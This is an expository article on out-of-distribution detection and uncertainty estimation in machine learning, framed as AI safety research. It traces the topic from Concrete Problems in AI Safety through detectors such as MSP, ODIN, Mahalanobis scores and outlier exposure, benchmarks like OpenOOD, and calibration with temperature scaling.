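# Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation as AI Safety Research

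## What distribution shift is and why it was called a safety problem

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given in use. A model can do very well on data that resemble its training data and badly on anything else, often with no outward sign that it is failing. Out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation are fields of machine learning that exist because of this problem. The first tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data, and the second tries to give a usable estimate of how likely each prediction is to be wrong.

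Statisticians were studying distribution shift by 2000. Between 2016 and 2019, some machine-learning researchers began to treat it as an AI safety problem. In their view, a safe system keeps working when its inputs change and gives a warning when it no longer does. It is disputed whether this view is relevant to the risks that motivate AI alignment (the effort to get AI systems to aim at what their designers or users intend).

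### What a classifier puts out

Most of the early experiments used classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, say a photograph stored as a long list of numbers, and gives it one label $y$ from a fixed list of $K$ classes. During training, an algorithm runs through many examples with known labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers bit by bit, so that the right label scores higher. After that the model computes one raw score per class for every new input. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

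$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) treats confidence as the probability that the answer is correct. A user would naturally read it the same way, but the formula does not guarantee that the two are equal.

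If a classifier's classes are cat, dog and horse, and their logits are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the cat logit from 2 to 5 increases the confidence in "cat" to 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace many confident errors to the fast growth of the exponential function, which means that small additions to a logit can change the probabilities a great deal. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, so even a photograph of a teapot comes out as some mixture of cat, dog and horse.

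### Two ways for the data to change

A model's training examples come from a distribution $p_0$, and the examples it meets in deployment come from a distribution $p^*$. Both are distributions over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$, and both factor as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often an input occurs and $p(y|x)$ is the probability of each label given that input. Most models rest on the assumption that $p_0$ and $p^*$ are the same, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption.

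*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates distribution shift with a driving example. A perception system trained on daytime traffic is used at night. The categories are the same, but the images look different and accuracy may suffer. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes, $p_0(x) \neq p^*(x)$, but the correct label for each input does not, $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$. If a bicycle appears and the system has no bicycle class, every label it can assign to the bicycle is wrong. This is semantic shift. A bicycle at night involves both, which is why the paper treats the two as independent axes.

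A model should still give the right answer at night, but it should give no answer for the bicycle. Yang and colleagues report that researchers use covariate shift mostly to test robustness (keeping accuracy when the inputs change) and semantic shift to test detectors. The terms are less precise than the mathematics. The survey by Yang and colleagues uses "label shift" as another name for semantic shift, while *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a change in how often each label occurs, as when a known disease becomes more common.

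### The cleaning robot and the speech recogniser

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) made distribution shift a safety problem in June 2016. The paper, by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, describes accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended harm that a badly designed system can cause once it is in use. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may have the right one but find it impractical to consult often. In the third case, the objective is right and the system would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect, but it acts on too little data, badly chosen data or too simple a model. Distribution shift belongs to this third case, so the paper's framing assumes a correct objective, a premise that matters a good deal to later critics.

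Their running example is a fictional robot that cleans up messes. In section 7, the part on distributional change, the robot has learned its trade on factory floors, where harsh cleaning materials work well. Somebody then puts it in an office, where the same materials do a lot of damage. The office may also contain pets, which the robot has never met and which it tries to wash with soap. (The paper's overview runs the move the other way, from office to factory; nothing hangs on it.)

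The speech recogniser in the same section is a real example. A system trained on clean recordings performs very poorly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions, and some of the authors had seen this while training their own systems. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei added the notorious case of Google's photo software labelling Black people as gorillas. He blamed this partly on training data that showed mostly white people, and argued that the software should have treated such a picture as unfamiliar and classified it cautiously.

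"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats misplaced confidence as the main danger of distribution shift. If a model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, a person or another part of the system could step in. But when a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, the case doesn't reach the doctor who would have caught the error. An agent controlling a power grid might wrongly but confidently perceive a shortage in one region and overload the grid to relieve it. A safety check that uses a learned vision system to decide whether the route ahead is clear can also fail without warning if the images differ enough from the training images.

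Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted two things from a model whose designer has plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. The model should (1) often perform well on $p^*$, and (2) know when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. Success at the second makes up for a good deal of failure at the first, since a cleaning robot that stops at the office door and calls someone leaves the office uncleaned but does no damage. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), its announcement of the paper, OpenAI similarly asked for systems that are robust to changed data "or at least fail gracefully".

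Later research adopted this framing, in which the central danger is silent failure and safety means both reliability and awareness of its limits. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described the problems the paper raised as minor at the time but important for future systems.

### Importance weighting

Section 7 surveys possible solutions without settling on one, and it begins with importance weighting. Suppose the shift is purely a covariate shift and both input densities are known. Then an exact correction exists. Let $L$ be the model's loss on an example, that is, a number for how wrong it is. The average loss in deployment is

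$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[L] = \int p^*(x)\,\mathbb{E}[L|x]\,dx = \int \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,p_0(x)\,\mathbb{E}[L|x]\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w(x)\,L], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The middle step only multiplies and divides by $p_0(x)$, and is valid because the expected loss at a given $x$ is the same in both settings. An input three times as common in deployment as in training gets a weight of three. With these weights, a designer can estimate performance on $p^*$ from old data, or retrain the model for it. The only condition is that $p_0$ gives some probability to every input that $p^*$ does, so reweighting can't account for pets in the office if the factory had none.

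The trouble is variance. Take a single number as input, with $p_0 = N(0,1)$ and $p^* = N(2,1)$: two bell curves of the same width, one shifted by two standard deviations. The weight works out as

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{2x-2}$$

A typical training example at $x=0$ gets a weight of 0.14, and a rare one at $x=3$ gets about 55. The mean weight under $p_0$ is exactly 1. For the mean squared weight, use the fact that $\mathbb{E}[e^{tx}] = e^{t^2/2}$ for a standard normal variable:

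$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w^2] = e^{-4}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{4x}] = e^{-4}\cdot e^{8} = e^4 \approx 55$$

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the training set, is the squared mean weight divided by the mean squared weight. Here it is $1/e^4$, or 1.8%, so 10,000 training examples are about as informative as 180 drawn from deployment. The fraction is so small because 16% of deployment inputs lie above 3, but only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 training examples do, and those few have to represent that whole region.

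Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, work out the same case for inputs made of $d$ numbers, each shifted by $\lambda$. The effective share is $e^{-d\lambda^2}$. With two coordinates shifted by 2, the 10,000 examples are worth about three. A shift of only 0.1 in each of 1,000 coordinates leaves less than one, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. Pixel values do not follow independent bell curves, so the formula does not give an estimate for real photographs, but it does show that the effective share falls as shifted coordinates are added. They also tested decision trees under artificial shifts on ten real datasets, most of them padded with noise to 32 features. Trees that used a few selected features and estimated weights often beat, by wide margins, trees that used all the features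 and the true weights, so knowing the weights exactly did not make up for the shortage of effective data.

Amodei and colleagues warned that the variance is "very large or even infinite" unless the two distributions are close. In the one-number example, the infinite case arises once the deployment curve has at least twice the variance of the training curve, even if the centre doesn't shift. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the usual guarantees need a finite mean squared weight, a condition that often doesn't hold in practice.

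In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that importance weights influence a deep network early in training, but that the influence fades with further passes through the data if the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Some common training techniques restored part of the effect, but there was no principled way to set the amount. Importance weighting is still widely used. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the theory still assumes that the weights are either bounded or known exactly.

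### Assumptions that nobody can check

A designer does not need weights if the model family is well specified, meaning that it contains the true relation between $x$ and $y$. One model is then best under both $p_0$ and $p^*$, and the only remaining error comes from having finitely many examples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) later proved that, for a large set of such problems, ordinary fitting on the training data alone is optimal up to a constant factor, and that weighting is useful only when the family is misspecified. In practice it usually is. Amodei and colleagues considered very expressive families as a remedy, up to the set of all Turing machines (idealised computer programs), but pointed out that a finite amount of data can only pick out programs up to a certain length. If the true relation requires a longer program, the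 model is still misspecified.

Their sharper objection applied to everything so far. Covariate shift assumes $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$, but the designer has no labels from deployment with which to check the right-hand side. They called the assumption both very strong and untestable, and thought untestability was the worse problem for safety. If the robot's camera delivers the same images of stains in the office as in the factory, but solvent is now the wrong treatment, then every weight equals 1, the correction changes nothing, and no statistic of the inputs reveals the problem. The method fails silently, although it was meant to prevent silent failures.

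Other assumptions can be checked more fully. One is that $p(y)$ changes but $p(x|y)$ does not, as when a clinic sees more influenza in winter but influenza looks the same. The inputs in deployment must then follow a mixture of the known classes' input distributions, so if no mixture fits, the assumption is false. However, the designer has to model how the inputs arise, and such generative models are even more fragile when misspecified.

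Partially specified models require fewer assumptions. The paper's example is a linear regression $y = \langle w^*, x\rangle + v$, where the only assumption about the noise $v$ is that it averages zero at every $x$. The noise may be skewed, or larger in some places than in others. This assumption is enough to identify the coefficients $w^*$, which minimise the squared error however the distribution of $x$ changes. Econometricians have built a large family of tools on this principle, including instrumental variables and the generalised method of moments. The paper left open whether the approach could extend to the complex tasks of modern machine learning or would give only very cautious predictions there.

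Unsupervised risk estimation directly addresses the second demand by using unlabelled data from $p^*$ to estimate how often a model errs there. It can work even when the shift is too large for the model to predict well, because it only has to report a high error rate. One method assumes that models' errors are independent. Suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Any two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of cases. The same formula gives accuracy from agreement, without labels. If every pair's agreement drops to 58% in a new setting, and the models still do better than guessing, their accuracy has fallen to 70%. But if background noise misleads all three in the same way, their agreement stays high and the method overestimates their accuracy, so it too depends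 heavily on an assumption about unobserved errors.

A simpler approach is to train a model on several distributions at once and hope that if it performs well on all of them, it will also perform well on a new one. One author had found that this worked in speech recognition. Even so, the paper recommended testing such models on data substantially different from anything in the training sets, and having a way to detect when an input is too novel for the model to predict well.

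The last proposal, "machine learning with contracts", is more a way of looking at the others. A software component comes with a contract that it will behave in a stated way when given inputs of a stated kind. The implicit contract of most learned systems guarantees good performance only if $p_0$ and $p^*$ are identical, which is hard to check and rarely true. The aim was to find weaker conditions that an engineer could reason about. For a partially specified model, for instance, the two distributions have to match only in the respects the model specifies.

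"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ends its section on distribution shift with a challenge to train a speech system on a standard dataset so that its confidence matches its accuracy on noisy and accented speech, even where that accuracy is poor. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who cite the paper in their opening lines, took up its demand that a system recognize when it is performing badly. They published tests on images, text and speech later in 2016.

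## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel split the problem into two tasks. Error detection is identifying which of the classifier's answers are wrong when the inputs come from the same source as the training data, and OOD detection is identifying inputs that come from a different source. Their baseline uses the same score $s(x)$ for both, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The classifier already computes this confidence score, so the method needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. A user picks a threshold $\delta$, accepts the answer if $s(x)$ is above it, and otherwise treats the input as suspect. A higher threshold flags more bad inputs but also more good ones.

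### Grading a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. The usual alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. At each threshold, the detector accepts some share of the in-distribution inputs (the true-positive rate) and wrongly accepts some share of the OOD inputs (the false-positive rate). The curve plots the first rate against the second for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD one.

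Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and three OOD inputs score 0.91, 0.70 and 0.60. Matching each in-distribution input with each OOD input gives nine pairs. The in-distribution input scores higher in every pair except 0.80 and 0.91, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

Later papers usually also report the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95). This is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, so a lower rate is better. With only three familiar inputs, the nearest equivalent is a threshold just under 0.80, which all three pass. The OOD input at 0.91 also passes, so the rate is 33%. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore still accept a third of OOD inputs.

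The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) also reflects how rare the targets are. If the targets are errors, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of errors in the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, got 1.7% of its test images wrong. MSP detected those errors with an AUROC of 97% but an AUPR of 48%. That AUPR is far better than the roughly 1.7% expected from a random detector, but a user who wanted to catch most of the errors would still get many false alarms.

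### Wrong as a value, useful as a ranking

MSP also separated right answers from wrong ones on ordinary test data. Its AUROC was 93% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, and 87% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Yet the average confidence of the wrong answers was 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100.

For the second task, Hendrycks and Gimpel gave trained classifiers inputs from other datasets. MSP distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes in the SUN dataset with an AUROC of 95%, and handwritten digits from notMNIST, a set of printed letters, with 85%. A speech recogniser's scores separated clean recordings from ones with background noise with an AUROC of 98% or more, but only after the experimenters left out the "blank" symbol, which the network predicts with high confidence at most moments. The weakest result came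 from a program trained on *Wall Street Journal* text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. MSP detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 80% but words from weblogs with only 61%, and the program's average confidence on the weblog words was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs are unusually close to the training text, but a detector is most useful when the difference is hard to see.

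The digit classifier gave images of Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, even though they contained no digits. MSP still detected the noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly scored higher. Detection depends only on the order of the scores. In the worked example above, the OOD inputs have an average confidence of 74% although every answer to them is wrong, and squaring all six scores would change every value without changing the AUROC. A user therefore can't read a threshold of 0.9 as "90% safe" and has to set the threshold based on the scores that familiar inputs get.

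The ranking also depends on whether the unfamiliar input disturbs the classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a second, more noise-resistant speech network. Distortion barely raised its error rate, from 29.7% to 30.4%, and MSP's average AUROC fell to 80%. They then trained an extra component to recognise artificially distorted inputs from the network's internal activity. It reached 97% on distortions that were not in its training data, which they took as evidence that others could beat the baseline.

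### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, left the trained classifier alone and changed the score in two ways. They called the method ODIN. It first divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$S_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the largest of these probabilities, $S_{\hat y}$, and computes the score again on the altered image:

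$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

Researchers also use temperature to make confidence match accuracy, but they use far milder values for that than ODIN's, which go up to 1,000. For a large $T$, the approximation $e^u \approx 1+u$ gives

$$S_{\hat y}(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The score has become a measure of how far the top logit stands above the average of all of them. Ordinary softmax mostly reflects the gap between the top logit and the runner-up. Take one input with logits 10, 5 and 0 and another with 6, 0 and 0. Plain MSP puts the second slightly higher (99.5% against 99.3%), because its runner-up is further behind. With a large temperature the first scores higher, since its top logit is 5 above the average and the other's is only 4. *A Unified Survey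 on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this as a return from probabilities to logits, and adds that the exact value of $T$ hardly matters once it is large. The pixel change helps for an empirical reason: the score usually rises more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones, which widens the gap.

ODIN cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped images from Tiny ImageNet (a set of photographs in 200 classes). On a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against resized images, it cut the FPR95 from 82.2% to 44.3%, a large improvement, though it still accepted nearly half of the OOD images as in-distribution.

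Liang and colleagues obtained these figures after choosing $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD test set, using 1,000 images held out from that set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original method therefore has a different $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset in the benchmark, and proposes setting $\varepsilon$ from in-distribution data alone. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but a deployed system would not have a labelled sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will encounter.

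### Distance in feature space

Softmax confidence is high when an input lies far from the boundaries between classes. An input can be far from every boundary and also far from every training example. For this reason Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured the distance to the training data instead. They did not do this with raw pixels. The layer just before the logits turns each input into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its features, and inputs of the same class tend to cluster there. For each class $c$ they computed the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features, together with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

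$$M(x) = \max_c\ -\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by its usual spread. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A deviation of 10 in the first feature adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 100.

Lee and colleagues added two things to their distance score: a pixel change like ODIN's and a weighted sum of scores from several layers. They tested each part with a CIFAR-10 classifier, using SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the OOD data. MSP reached an AUROC of 89.9%, ODIN 96.7% and the full method 99.1%. The distance alone reached 93.9%, below ODIN, so the full method's lead came from the additions. They learned the layer weights from validation samples, which again raises the question of where such samples would come from, but they reported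 that performance held up when they tuned on in-distribution data alone.

### Training on outliers

The methods so far try to find a better score for a classifier that has never seen an outlier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the training instead. During a short extra round of training, the classifier sees its normal examples, which it should label correctly, and a large pool of unrelated images, on which it should spread its probability evenly over the classes. With $p_k(x)$ for the softmax probability of class $k$, the quantity to minimise is

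$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The second term is smallest when all $K$ probabilities are equal. With three classes, it is 1.10 for an even split and 3.08 for probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, so it penalizes confident answers to outliers. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images.

The hope is that a classifier trained to be unsure about one broad collection of foreign images will also be unsure about kinds it has never seen. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues used different outliers for training and testing, and unlike Liang and colleagues they did not tune the method to each test set. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, the FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. With Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data, it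 fell from 66.3% to 14.0%. (This paper counts the OOD inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers, and is not comparable with ODIN's.) A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers also became better at detecting emojis. Variety in the outliers seems to matter, because when Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as the outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of input no better than before.

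### Why confidence rises far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that classifiers built from a very common type of network become highly confident on inputs extremely unlike their training data.

These networks combine linear layers with the ReLU function, $\max(0,t)$, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is a function made of flat pieces. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear, $z_k(x) = \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it travels outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the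 line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. If $m$ is the class with the highest rate, its confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} e^{-\alpha\langle v_m - v_k,\,x\rangle + a_k - a_m}}$$

Every exponent in the sum falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows, so the sum tends to 0 and the confidence tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region, and it covers almost every direction. With two classes whose logits differ by $0.5\alpha$, confidence is 62% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$. With a temperature of 1,000, confidence still tends to 1, but $\alpha$ must be a thousand times as large to reach the same values.

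Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They tested the idea anyway by brightening noise images until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median brightening factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 1.5 for a digit classifier. When they then clipped the pixels back to the allowed range, over 98% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

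Some classifiers avoid this defect. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of functions that peak at training examples and approach zero far from them. Far from all the training examples, the logits therefore become nearly equal and confidence approaches $1/K$. For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues proposed training on noise images, altered to make the classifier as confident as possible, until it gave every class equal probability. Average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Confidence stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images much more, so the method did not help with unfamiliar objects close to the training data.

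### Re-tests on larger and cleaner benchmarks

By 2022 there were dozens of detectors, most with their own test data. According to *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), most earlier work used small datasets that looked little like the training data and were therefore easy to detect. *OpenOOD* (2022) put 35 methods into one benchmark. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to about 40 methods and to ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

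The revision also corrected several practices. It tuned each detector on separate validation images, where earlier papers, including those on ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, had used test samples. It dropped two sets of resized images from the ODIN experiments because visible artefacts made them trivial to spot. And it kept the categories of training outliers apart from those of test outliers, which the first version of the benchmark had failed to do. The tests come in two grades. Near-OOD images are hard to tell from the familiar ones, and far-OOD images are easier. The AUROCs for the four methods above, in per cent, were:

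| Method (near / far) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 | not run |

ODIN keeps its advantage over MSP only on far-OOD images, and not on CIFAR-10. The plain Mahalanobis score, designed to improve on MSP, is worse than MSP in every column and close to guessing on the near-OOD images of ImageNet-1K. The version that combines several layers is worse still. Outlier exposure holds up best, but its lead over MSP on near-OOD images shrinks from about seven or eight points on the CIFAR sets to 1.5 on ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 classes. Zhang and colleagues did not run it on the full 1,000 classes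 because they could hardly find training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers. They found that no single method was best throughout. The best method on ImageNet-1K, which adjusts the network's internal activity before scoring, reached 95.7% on far-OOD images but only 78.2% on near-OOD ones, two points above MSP.

Researchers have since improved the Mahalanobis score in two steps, which *MahaVar* (2026) describes. The first measures the distance to each class relative to a general reference distribution, which alone raised the near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K from 55.4% to 77.0% in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The second scales all feature vectors to the same length so that they fit the bell-curve assumption better. These gains may not carry over to other fields, since *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) cites medical and industrial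 benchmarks on which many detectors vary widely in performance. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that many methods that beat MSP at OOD detection do worse than MSP on the first of Hendrycks and Gimpel's two tasks, telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

The hardest test set so far comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026). It draws on images in ImageNet's validation set that a recent relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators kept 655 that clearly show something else, such as a tropical fish originally labelled an electric ray. These images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so a detector can't exploit a difference in style. Among 21 detectors on eight classifiers, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from a repaired Mahalanobis score on a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters. MSP's FPR95 ranged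 from 70.5% to 85.8%, and the best other detector on each classifier beat it by between 5 and 16 points. ODIN and outlier exposure were not tested.

The set is deliberately extreme, since every image in it had already misled a human labeller. The best modern classifier does far better on older sets, and some of its apparent failures on them were due to errors in the data. Eleven popular OOD sets contained pictures of familiar classes, and a detector that correctly accepted such a picture was marked wrong. Cleaning samples of these sets lowered that classifier's average FPR95, with the best detector for each set, from 22.6% to 12.2%.

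Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text. Such a model can compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with a list of names for things outside them, and flag the picture if the second list fits better. The best FPR95 was about 51% when a language model wrote the list by naming close relatives of each known class, and 6% when the list held the true names of the foreign objects. The images were recognisable enough, but detecting them this reliably required having the objects' names in advance.

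## Whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy

A detector works if familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones, whatever the scores are. A doctor who reads "90%" next to a diagnosis needs more than that, because she will act on the number. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Guo and colleagues define it formally. Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ its true label, $\hat Y$ the model's answer and $\hat P$ its confidence in that answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if

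$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

This definition covers only the top answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives a stricter version that applies to every class, before using the weaker one. Under this stricter version, if a classifier gives each photograph in a set 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for horse, then 24% of the photographs have to show dogs.

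No finite test set can verify the equation exactly, since confidence is a continuous number and few predictions share the same value. The usual workaround sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. A reliability diagram plots this accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a dramatic dip may come from five images. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap by the bin's size. With $n$ predictions in all and $|B_m|$ in bin $m$,

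$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.95, of which 48 are right, and 40 at 0.65, of which 24 are right. The accuracies are 0.80 and 0.60, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin, here 0.15. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, but they found it very sensitive to the choice of bins. After one recalibration method, a CIFAR-10 network had an ECE of 0.54% but a maximum error of 72.64%, presumably because confidence and accuracy differed widely in one nearly empty bin.

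### Why accurate networks became overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016. LeNet got 44.9% of the test images wrong, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.9%. The ResNet got only 27.8% wrong, but its ECE was 16.5%. Most of the other networks they tested, on text as well as images, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

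They then varied the design of their CIFAR-100 networks to see what affected the ECE. It grew substantially with depth (more layers) and width (more filters per layer), even where the extra capacity reduced classification errors. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals between layers to speed up training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that designers had largely stopped using, improved calibration, even well past the point where accuracy was best.

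Their explanation starts from the log loss, $-\log p_y$, which training minimises. Here $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Raising $p_y$ from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.001. A large network has enough capacity to do this for nearly every training image. But it still makes mistakes on test images, and the extra confidence increases the loss on those mistakes. If the correct class gets a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9.

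The training curves of one ResNet fit this account. Test error and test loss both dropped sharply when the training schedule reduced the step size. The test loss then began to rise again as the network overfit the log loss, while the error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. Stopping training when accuracy peaks will therefore leave the network with poor probabilities.

Guo and colleagues found that ECE changed with these design choices, but they say they cannot claim that the choices caused the change. The miscalibration must come from fitting a finite training set, because only the true probabilities minimise the average log loss over the whole distribution. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, say that even this explanation may be too simple. They cite later theoretical work in which calibration does not simply worsen as a model gets more parameters.

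### Temperature scaling

The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommend, like ODIN, divides the logits by a temperature. Training finishes first, and the network's weights stay fixed from then on. The designer runs a held-out set of labelled examples through the network, records the logits, and searches for the single number $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on those examples:

$$\hat q = \max_k\ \text{softmax}(z/T)_k$$

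The system then divides the logits of every new input by the same $T$. For logits of 5, 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.95 at $T=1$ and 0.77 at $T=2$. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

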